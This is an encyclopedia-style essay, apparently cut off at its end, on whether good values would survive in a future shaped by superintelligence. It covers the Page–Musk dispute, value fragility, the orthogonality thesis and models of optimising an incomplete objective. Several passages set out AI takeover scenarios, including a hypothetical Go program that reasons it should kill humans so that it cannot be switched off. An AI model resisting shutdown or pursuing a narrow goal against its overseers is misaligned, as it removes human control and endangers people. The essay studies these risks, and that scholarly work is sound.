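# Whether good values would survive in a universe shaped by advanced AI, and whether people may fight for their own

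## The question and its terms

Whether good values would survive in a universe shaped by advanced AI is a question in moral philosophy and in the study of AI's long-term effects. The premise is that people will one day build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and that such systems, or competition among them, will strongly influence what happens on Earth and perhaps well beyond it. Writers disagree about whether the things humans care about would last, and about how far people may insist on them. A person might want a human future, and work for one, without being able to prove that it is the best one available.

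Both disagreements came up in an argument between Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, and Elon Musk, at a party in California's Napa Valley on the night of 18 July 2015. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was a guest, is the best source for it. According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and do not try to stop or enslave them. Page thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking for details, such as why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", a variant of the word animal ethicists use for prejudice in favour of one's own species. Tegmark explains it as treating some life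 forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

Other accounts give more of the argument but disagree on details. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two people who attended for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report. They write that Page predicted many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and that Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. According to Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, Page asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable, and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Isaacson dates the quarrel to a birthday party in 2013, but Tegmark, who was there, gives an exact date in a different year, and Metz, Weise and colleagues give the same year as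 Tegmark.

Musk has often retold the story himself. In April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the company exists because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In a longer extract from the testimony, published in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk says Page thought human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. Tegmark records nothing so extreme. He describes Page as expecting digital minds to turn out well, which doesn't imply that Page wouldn't mind if they killed everyone. Musk also had a stake in the lawsuit in which he was testifying.

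### Three questions in one quarrel

Page and Musk were arguing about several questions at once. One was which values will in fact shape the future. Page expected free digital minds to bring about something good, Musk feared that they would destroy humanity, and events could in principle prove either man wrong. Another question was whether it matters if the values that win are not human ones, which no event could settle. In Isaacson's account, Page thought it did not matter, provided that the machines were conscious. A third question was whether people may resist a future they dislike, and Musk's remark "I am pro-human" bears on this one. In those words he was saying that he was on humanity's side, not that humans are better than whatever might replace them, which leaves open whether he had any right to take that side.

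Someone can answer one of these questions without answering the others. A person might expect machines to take over, believe that a machine civilisation would be as good as a human one, and still think that humans may fight to stay. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a thought experiment on this point. Astronomers detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens have far better technology, are presumably conscious, and have hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether humans should defeat them if some science-fiction trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus, made it possible.

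Alexander bets that even Page would support the human side. His explanation is that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. The same reaction could also come from loyalty to one's own kind. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if the aliens arrive peacefully, because a peaceful fleet violates nobody's rights but may still leave humans with a much smaller place in the universe.

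### What it would mean to survive

"Survive" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that humans go on living, or that the future satisfies human preferences (what people want, for themselves or for the world). It may also mean that the future contains a great deal of objective good, which is good regardless of what anyone wants or believes, if such a thing exists.

One of Alexander's stories shows how human survival, the satisfaction of human preferences and the amount of objective good can differ. AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live beside humans for a while, and some of the two merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then colonise the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. Meanwhile, the humans die out, perhaps because they found robot lovers more fun than real relationships. Nobody forced them, and they got the company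 they preferred, so their preferences about their own lives were largely satisfied, although any wish for descendants was not. The amount of objective good could be enormous or close to nothing, depending on matters that Alexander goes on to discuss, above all whether the AIs are conscious.

Extinction therefore need not end everything good, and human survival does not guarantee much that is good. The research group Forethought distinguishes Surviving from Flourishing, which is roughly the value the future would have if humanity survives. William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) with Fin Moorhouse, had earlier guessed that a future in which humanity survives would, on average, achieve under 1% of its potential value. After working through the essay's arguments, he raised his estimate to 5% to 10%. These are one philosopher's judgements, and nobody can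 measure this value. But on either estimate, most of the value at stake is in doubt even if humanity avoids extinction.

People want some things that they would stop wanting if they knew more. Philosophers therefore also speak of idealised preferences, meaning what someone would want if they knew more and had reflected longer and better. Forethought gives the example of a man who wants to buy his partner a birthday present. He strongly suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests any special weight, and would spend the money differently. It is far from obvious that he will, or should, take this wiser self's advice. Forethought suspects that some people would see their reflective selves as undesirably alien. A future that satisfied everyone's idealised preferences might therefore dismay people as they are now.

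### Moral truth and moral motivation

Whether there is any objective good to preserve depends on a much older dispute about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If two neighbours disagree about whether it is wrong to keep a dog on a short chain all day, a realist who thinks the question has an answer will say that one of them is mistaken, even if everyone else on their street approves of the chain.

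Subjectivism is the view that moral truth depends on the attitudes of the person judging. In its simplest form, one outcome is morally better than another exactly when you prefer it. Each neighbour can then be right by his own standard, and their dispute is only a conflict between what they want. More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to idealised preferences. The neighbour who approves of the chain may not know how much the dog suffers, and if he would change his mind on finding out, then the chain is wrong by his own standard. This allows for moral mistakes, but it does not guarantee that the neighbours will agree. Someone has to choose the method of idealising, and people differ over which arguments they find persuasive and how far they are willing to depart from their initial convictions.

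Academic philosophers often count subjectivism as a "non-robust" kind of realism, since it allows moral claims to be true, but Forethought classes it as anti-realism because it recognises no moral facts independent of minds. For readers who find the idea of moral realism confused, Forethought suggests asking instead whether humans, aliens and AIs with very different starting points would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether only creatures with similar starting points would. This question is an imperfect substitute because there might be moral truths that most minds never find, and very different minds might all converge on the same error.

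If there are moral truths, would discovering one change what a person does? According to moral internalism, sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. A person who comes to believe that stealing is wrong will therefore, other things being equal, become more averse to stealing. Externalists deny this. They think someone could sincerely come to believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal.

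Even if internalism is true, the motivation that comes with a moral belief might be weak, and greed or fear could outweigh it. People can also avoid beliefs that would require them to give something up, and Forethought wonders whether this is why many dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. An externalist would point to someone who agrees with the lecture and still gives nothing. This behaviour does not decide between the theories, because an internalist can always reply that the listener did not sincerely agree, or was motivated too weakly to act.

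Another distinction is between two ways of caring about the good. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better, she cares about the good *de re* ("of the thing itself"), meaning that she cares about helping the poor, which she takes to be good. If she would change course, she cares, at least in part, about the good *de dicto* ("of what is said"), meaning whatever turns out to be best. This can also give her a motive to find out what is best.

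Neither attitude is selfish, and plenty of people have some of each. Forethought's impression is that concern for the good *de dicto* is fairly rare. Most people want more of the particular things they like, and don't act as though they were deeply ignorant of moral facts and keen to discover them. Musk's fondness for humanity, as Isaacson reports it, sounds *de re*, since nothing in his reply suggests he would give it up if he learned that digital life was better.

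### Reasons for everyone and reasons for someone

Page in effect accused Musk of caring about humans for a bad reason. Whether the reason was bad depends partly on what kinds of reason there are. Agent-neutral reasons hold for everyone. If a house is on fire, any passer-by has a reason to call the fire brigade. Agent-relative reasons hold for someone because of who they are. A mother has a reason to go to her daughter's school concert that the man next door does not.

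One way to tell them apart is to look at the principle behind the reason. "Everyone should reduce suffering" gives all people the same aim, whereas "everyone should look after their own children" gives different parents different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011) describes three main, mutually incompatible ways philosophers have made the distinction, and favours a slightly modified version of the one that starts from principles.

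Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, have usually relied only on agent-neutral reasons. On their view, as *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons* describes it, the real value of a state of affairs does not depend on the point of view of whoever is acting. The survival of humanity would then have the same value whether a human or an AI was making the decision. If there are also agent-relative reasons, a human might have a reason to side with humans that an AI lacks, even if humans were no more valuable than AIs. By the same reasoning, AIs, if they have reasons at all, might be equally justified in siding with AIs.

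In philosophy, partiality means giving extra weight to one's own people, kind or projects because they are one's own. Few people object when a mother favours her daughter, but many object when an employer favours his own race. Calling Musk a "specieist" likens his preference for humans to the employer's, and a defender of Musk would have to show that it is more like the mother's.

### The main positions

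Writers disagree about whether good values will survive. Some think they will vanish unless people manage to build them into AI. These writers rely on value fragility, the claim that a future optimised for even slightly wrong values would lose nearly all its worth. More hopeful writers expect a superintelligence to discover the good and follow it. Their critics cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Others doubt that the character of any single AI will matter much. They expect competition to decide which values survive, favouring those that help their holders grow and gather resources. Metz and colleagues report that Page also expected competition to decide, and hoped that the winners would also be the best.

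Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Tegmark calls a closely related outlook digital utopianism. He considers Page its most influential exponent and also names the roboticist Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the writer David A. Price calls people with this general outlook "cheerful apocalyptics" and counts Sutton among them. Alexander takes a position somewhere in between. He can imagine AIs to which he would be comfortable ceding the future, but he doubts that such AIs will appear by default.

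Some philosophers hold that humans may prefer and defend a human future without first proving that it is best. Stricter impartialists reply that a preference for one's own species needs the same justification as any other. Those who accept the preference must still say whether people may act on it only by persuasion and bargaining or also by force. A successionist need not oppose Musk on this point, because someone can consistently believe that AI successors would be an improvement and that nobody may impose them on people who object.

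## The view that good values vanish unless AI inherits them

The best-known case for value fragility comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superintelligence. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. That inheritance includes "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals, so his view allows moral opinions to change.

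### One missing value

Yudkowsky holds that human value has many parts and that losing just one can ruin the whole. His main example is boredom, the human wish not to keep doing the same thing. In his scenario, a superintelligence that had almost every human value but lacked boredom would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time, as far into space as it could reach.

Leaving out other values would do similar damage. A mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything outside it. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Another mind might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so there might be nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this second kind of mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission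 would be fatal, but he does not claim this of every value.

He then argues that nothing else would supply what was missing, since valuable things come about because a mind that values them acts to produce them. The standard example of a mind without such values is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips. It has no reason to make room for novelty or friendship, even if it doesn't hate them, and if it is powerful enough, nobody else can make room for them either.

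Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would notice that endless repetition is pointless and change its goals. He thinks this hope, which has serious defenders, assumes that all minds share the human standard of what is pointless. He also doubts that boredom is so useful that any mind without it would fail. He argues that an efficient machine would look for better options only for as long as it expected to gain by it, and then use the best one it had found. Someone new to a town does well to choose restaurants in the same way, trying several and then going back to the best. People also want something new for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity that evolution happened to give them.

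His essay mostly states its conclusion and doesn't defend each of these steps at length. He says the conclusion draws on about three-quarters of his earlier posts for the blog Overcoming Bias.

### The charge of parochialism

Page called Musk a specieist, and Yudkowsky expects a similar objection, that the whole future shouldn't have to keep to the tastes of one species. He replies that he would be delighted by a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, and he expects such a galaxy if things go right. If AI doesn't inherit good values, he expects something dull. He suspects that people who call him provincial have never pictured anything that dull and are instead imagining strange worlds they would enjoy visiting.

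*Cosmopolitan value*, an encyclopedia entry on the same dispute, treats it as a disagreement about facts. Both sides would welcome a weird civilisation of machines who appreciated their own lives and would be horrified by what a paperclip maximiser did with the galaxies, but they disagree about which to expect.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, adds that an AI would also have to inherit the wish for a varied and tolerant future. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he says he wants an AI that cares about everyone getting the ice cream they enjoy, aliens included, but critics hear him asking for one that prefers vanilla because he does. His wish is broader than a taste for vanilla, but it is still a human one, and other minds need not share it. For example, an alien ant-queen may feel no goodwill toward people who think of her fondly and hope she gets what she wants.

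Soares says he is stating a position more than arguing for it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that he did not dispute the narrow claim in the title. He objected to the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. He argued that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures are powerless, and that an AI with equally slight concern might let humans go on living with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

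Soares doubted that people are kind in quite this way. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend it helping the fish become creatures who understood friendship. An AI that was kind to humans in the same way might turn them into something they would hate to be. Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they saw that the creatures they were helping disliked the help.

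If Christiano is right, human survival is more likely, but an AI could save humanity with a trillionth of the resources and use nearly everything else for its other goals. Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about what the rest of the universe would be worth. On that question, Christiano says people such as Sutton think the paperclip example is persuasive because it assumes from the start that whatever AIs build will be sterile.

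### What happens to the goods a target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why an AI would destroy something it merely ignored. In the model, a human cares about several goods and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one good means less of another. The human can change the world only through a robot, whose target includes only some of the goods. The robot changes the world step by step to better meet that target, which is its only connection to what the human wants.

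Their example is a website that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely difficult to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the target. The site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. The figures below are illustrative values that fit these formulas.

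| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimiser helps at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. It then continues past the best balance, and users end up worse off than at the start, even though the target score has risen throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two goods they put in the target.

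They also prove, more generally, that if the robot ever settles into a final state, every good that its target omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by taking a little more from that good and spending the freed resources on a good in the target, so it would not yet have settled. The robot reduces the omitted goods because they use resources that would raise its score elsewhere, not out of malice.

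In the model, unlimited losses require two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typical when extra amounts of a good matter less and less, or require giving up more and more of the others. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, whichever incomplete target the human chose.

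In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Carlsmith groups value fragility with "extremal Goodhart", in which a measure can track what people want in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when someone pushes the measure to an extreme. This happens with the website between the second and third rows of the table.

But the model supports a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's, about goods that the target omits altogether. If the designers had included diversity and well-being but given them only 80% of their proper weight, the optimiser would have reached a true utility of about 19.9 out of a possible 20. At a tenth of the proper weight, it would have reached about 15.5. In this example, a slightly wrong target does almost no harm, and even omitting both goods loses less than a third of the possible utility. Catastrophe requires a good that can fall much further.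 Freedom from suffering may be one, since there always seems to be room for more suffering, but novelty presumably cannot fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves every omitted good exactly as it found it, a suitably chosen target brings only gains. This is hard to arrange when the list of omitted goods is long and partly unknown. The result also depends on nobody changing the target. If the human keeps revising it so that it always mentions whatever matters most at the time, improvement is guaranteed for a while, provided that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. Someone who fears superintelligence will doubt that it would meet the last two conditions.

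### A narrow target even for humans

On the website, total value is the sum of four goods. If the goods were multiplied instead, the last row of the table would be worth nothing, because two of them have fallen to zero. So the harm from a single failure depends on how the goods combine.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, suggests that the value of the future is often better pictured as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, than as their average. Ten factors at 0.8 each average 0.8, but their product is about 0.11, so nearly nine-tenths of the value is missing without any disaster. If one of the ten is zero, as in Yudkowsky's boredom example, the product is zero however high the other nine are.

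Moorhouse and MacAskill give six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would lift the product to about 0.64. They think a person's life can work like this too. Someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression may have a life whose overall quality is much closer to that of an average life than to that of the best.

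Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry beyond futures run by AIs with alien goals. Their test case is a future they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. People are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, war has ended, and nature has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much could still be wrong with this future.

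If more happy lives are better, the society might be far too small, since there are billions of galaxies to live in. It might own digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them votes and so hand control to a fast-growing population that does not care about what made human life valuable. It might fill the universe with blissful machines when what matters is friendship and achievement, or make the opposite mistake. Its citizens could be content while making any of these mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that societies have usually lived with moral catastrophes, such as slavery, that many of their members could not see, and that on many moral views people are living in one now.

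If they are right, inheriting human values is not enough. Forethought's list of dangers includes a society that keeps the values of the early twenty-first century and so misses what longer reflection would have taught it. It also includes values that drift away from human ones until they are worthless, which is Yudkowsky's fear.

The product model is a toy model, and its results are sensitive to its assumptions. In its basic form, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. Real factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat animals well is probably more likely to treat digital minds well. If all five factors were perfectly correlated, the average would be one-sixth, more than five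 times as high. Someone who thinks that great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity will also reject the assumption that the factors multiply.

### Where the 5 to 10% comes from

MacAskill's estimate that the future, given survival, will be worth 5% to 10% of what it could be does not come from this model. With five factors, the model's average happens to fall within that range, at between 6% and 7% of the score of its best futures, but with ten factors it is only about 2%, so the match means little.

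The estimate depends on whether people would steer towards a narrow target once they had the chance. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Some people might come to hold the right moral view and bargain with everyone else for most of what it recommends. But most people may never care much about the good *de dicto* (whatever is in fact good), and those who do may face threats from others willing to make the world worse to extract concessions. MacAskill's figure is his judgement of how these arguments balance. It rose to nearly 10% when he first met some of them, then fell slightly after he analysed them in more depth.

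It matters mainly for deciding what to work on. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes both essays, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best possible one. He describes these numbers as close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2% of the best possible value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't conclude that work on improving the future is 36 times as important, since progress on it may be much harder.

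The calculation treats both extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI as worth roughly nothing. So MacAskill starts from a position close to Yudkowsky's on the value of a universe run by AIs with the wrong goals, though his argument about how good the future would be if humanity survives is new.

### Views on which a good future is easier

Many people would say that the common-sense utopia is already about as good as a future could be. Whether they can defend this depends on how value grows with resources. On linear views, twice the resources used equally well give twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

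Linear views also complicate the boredom example. Forethought argues that, on these views, the best outcome contains as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a planet with a long and varied history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In the second case, the universe Yudkowsky considers ruined would be close to ideal. Anyone who believed this would still have reason to fear a superintelligence with slightly different goals, because it could fill the galaxies with copies of the wrong thing.

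Bounded views hold that value has an upper limit. A common-sense utopia could come close to that limit only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. A limit on the value of the whole universe would not help, because the universe is probably so large that human actions would barely change its total value. Over such a small range, value still grows roughly in proportion to resources.

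How the view handles bad things also matters. Suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems with good lives, except that one part in 10²² is bad, which in total amounts to one star system of misery. If the view caps the value of goods and bads separately, and one star system of good is enough to get more than halfway to the first cap, then one star system of misery gets more than halfway to the second, and the future loses over half its value. If the view subtracts the bads from the goods before applying a cap, the flaw makes almost no difference, and a near-best future is fairly easy to reach.

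Moorhouse and MacAskill find this last kind of view implausible. It implies that a future with millions of galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, is worth no more than extinction, but that adding one small utopia around one star would make it one of the great futures. Linear views also have strange implications. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which Forethought concedes can look fanatical. Someone who finds that gamble harder to accept than the small utopia's outsized effect has a fair reason to keep the bounded view.

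People who are unsure which view is right can try to average across them. In one of Forethought's examples, someone splits their credence equally among three views. A linear view values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and two bounded views value it at 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. This result depends on treating the gap between extinction and the best possible future as equally important on all three views. Forethought rejects this method because it would make people give linear views less weight if they learned that the universe was bigger than they had thought.

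If the bounded view is right, *No Easy Eutopia* is largely wrong, but Yudkowsky's argument is hardly affected. A universe of paperclips would still contain no common-sense utopia, even if value has a low upper limit.

### Values that are not targets

Yudkowsky, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, writes as though human values could in principle be written down and given to a machine. Schmer-Galunder (2026) disputes this in *Culture in the Code*, a review that draws on anthropology. She argues that values arise from what people do together and make little sense outside it, so a more precise or complete list would not solve the problem. Treating values as quantities to maximise can destroy the practices that gave them meaning.

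One of her examples comes from the political scientist James Scott. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began to plant timber trees at regular intervals and clear away everything else. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. But without undergrowth and leaf litter, the soil became poorer, and disease and storms did more damage. The harm took generations to show, and foresters then had to bring in fertiliser and reintroduce birds and insects.

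The foresters' story resembles that of the website that sacrificed diversity for revenue, but the foresters undermined their own goal, because timber production depended on the undergrowth. A superintelligence would presumably understand what its goals required and keep it. The omitted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are in a worse position than the undergrowth, since the robot can do without them indefinitely.

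Schmer-Galunder therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that optimising for the wrong thing is dangerous, but disagrees with him about what would help. She wants the communities affected to have more say in interpreting their own values, and she wants some things not to be optimised at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come slightly closer to her position when they recommend treating the design of targets as a continuing exchange between people and machines. But communities can go on working out their values only if the most powerful systems around them allow it. An AI would allow it only if it cared about those communities or was under somebody's control, and if it is to care about them, something like the inheritance of values that Yudkowsky describes is still necessary.

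### Futures worse than nothing

The product model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never give a future a negative value. The worst future it allows is an empty universe, yet a universe full of suffering would be worse. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two failures scored at −0.5 would multiply to +0.25. The model has to subtract bad things separately.

Leaving out bad futures can make survival look good when its expected value is negative. Suppose nine futures in ten are worth 10% of the best, and the tenth is as bad as the best is good. The average is then slightly below zero, so making survival more likely would make the expected outcome worse.

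MacAskill acknowledges that the series concentrates on making good futures better and mostly sets aside those that are worse than nothing. In draft work he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods, but he defends the focus because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and because he thinks the worst outcomes are hard to prevent. He is "far from certain" that making good futures better should come first.

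The omission also affects Yudkowsky's argument, in which a missing value usually leads to a dull universe. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, so there may be nobody to suffer, whereas an AI that has inherited part of human morality may create a great many minds and treat them badly. In the discussion of Soares's post, another commenter asked why an AI that had picked up a trace of human kindness might not also pick up a trace of the pleasure humans take in watching enemies suffer. If it can, inheriting most of human value could turn out worse than inheriting none.

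## The view that a superintelligence would discover and follow the good

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that an AI will keep the goals it starts with. If a superintelligence would instead examine its goals and drop the worthless ones, giving it the right goals at the start would matter much less. Many people find it natural to think that a mind clever enough to take over the galaxies would surely notice that making paperclips is a poor use of them.

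### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the standard reply, the orthogonality thesis, in 2012. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes" (quoted in Dung 2024, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*), meaning that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. Intelligence here means only skill at achieving goals, whatever they are.

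The thesis is false if taken literally. *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper defending it, gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to be an idiot. Such an agent would not stay intelligent for long. A goal so complicated that it took five planets' worth of material to write down would also cripple any agent that had it. The paper excludes such goals and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

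Threats provide another kind of exception. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser adopts this goal, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. Adopting the goal leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its own goal of making them. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore distinguish a strong thesis from a weak one. The case counts against the strong thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not against the weak thesis, that each such pair is possible in some environment.

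The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for inferring from this modest claim that hostile AI is likely. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect nearly every superintelligence that people build to be kind. Denying the thesis outright is much harder. According to *General purpose intelligence*, anyone who does so must believe that there is some goal that no efficient program could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to write one.

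### Moral learning and general learning

People who reason well in general might also reason well about right and wrong. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. But many of those who left were Jewish and did not need unusual intelligence to see what was wrong with Nazism, which weakens the example.

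Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a more careful version of this idea. He defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton suggests that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond properly to evidence. If so, an AI that learned well enough to become highly intelligent would also become morally sensitive, and that sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits.

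Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because he does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If he is right, immoral superintelligences might be possible but rare. According to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton's lectures on AI concentrated on the partially intelligent systems already in use, such as those that drive cars, rather than on superintelligence.

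Dung replies that understanding morality does not supply a motive to follow it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and not want to act on their conclusions. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will usually have no reason to replace that goal with a moral one, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. Changing his loyalties would be bad for that goal, because he might then join the other side.

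This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral knowledge alone would reform a paperclip maximiser. It is less effective against Railton, whose definition of moral sensitivity includes responding appropriately. If learning about the world also shapes what a mind cares about, a highly intelligent AI might never have had paperclips as its only goal. Psychopaths' cognitive deficits suggest that thinking and caring are linked, but Dung also mentions psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality well and are unmoved by it.

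### Whether an AI would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that AI will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they claim that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two together make a valid argument that superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

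Müller and Cannon argue that a mind with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or stop playing because something more important has come up. Their main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. To see that being turned off matters, the program must already think about things outside the game, and they find it arbitrary to suppose that its thinking would stop there.

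They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence threatens human existence. They do not conclude that the program would be moral. They even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They add that powerful AI with merely instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

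Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the program could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it might conclude that nothing does. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more games of Go won" to the program, then it is false that sparing humanity would be better when the number of wins is the same either way. The program would see this clearly and keep pursuing wins. Häggström suggests that humans change their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they want.

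Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not outgrow its narrow outlook and start preserving ecosystems instead. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply maximising paperclips. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which a believer in moral truth may deny.

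Humans often seem to revise their final goals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would too. Dung offers two replies. The first is that humans never revise their final goals either, because these are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen. This is hard to reconcile with a prisoner who starves to death on hunger strike. The second is that a superintelligence may differ from humans, because training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, whereas human goals and reasoning may be more entangled. This reply seems more promising, but it depends on how people build AI.

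Some realists believe that rationality includes having sensible goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. He knows all the relevant facts, including that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, yet his preference seems plainly irrational. If it is, being rational requires more than finding the means to one's ends. But greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change his preference, because he isn't missing any relevant facts.

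### From moral truth to moral action

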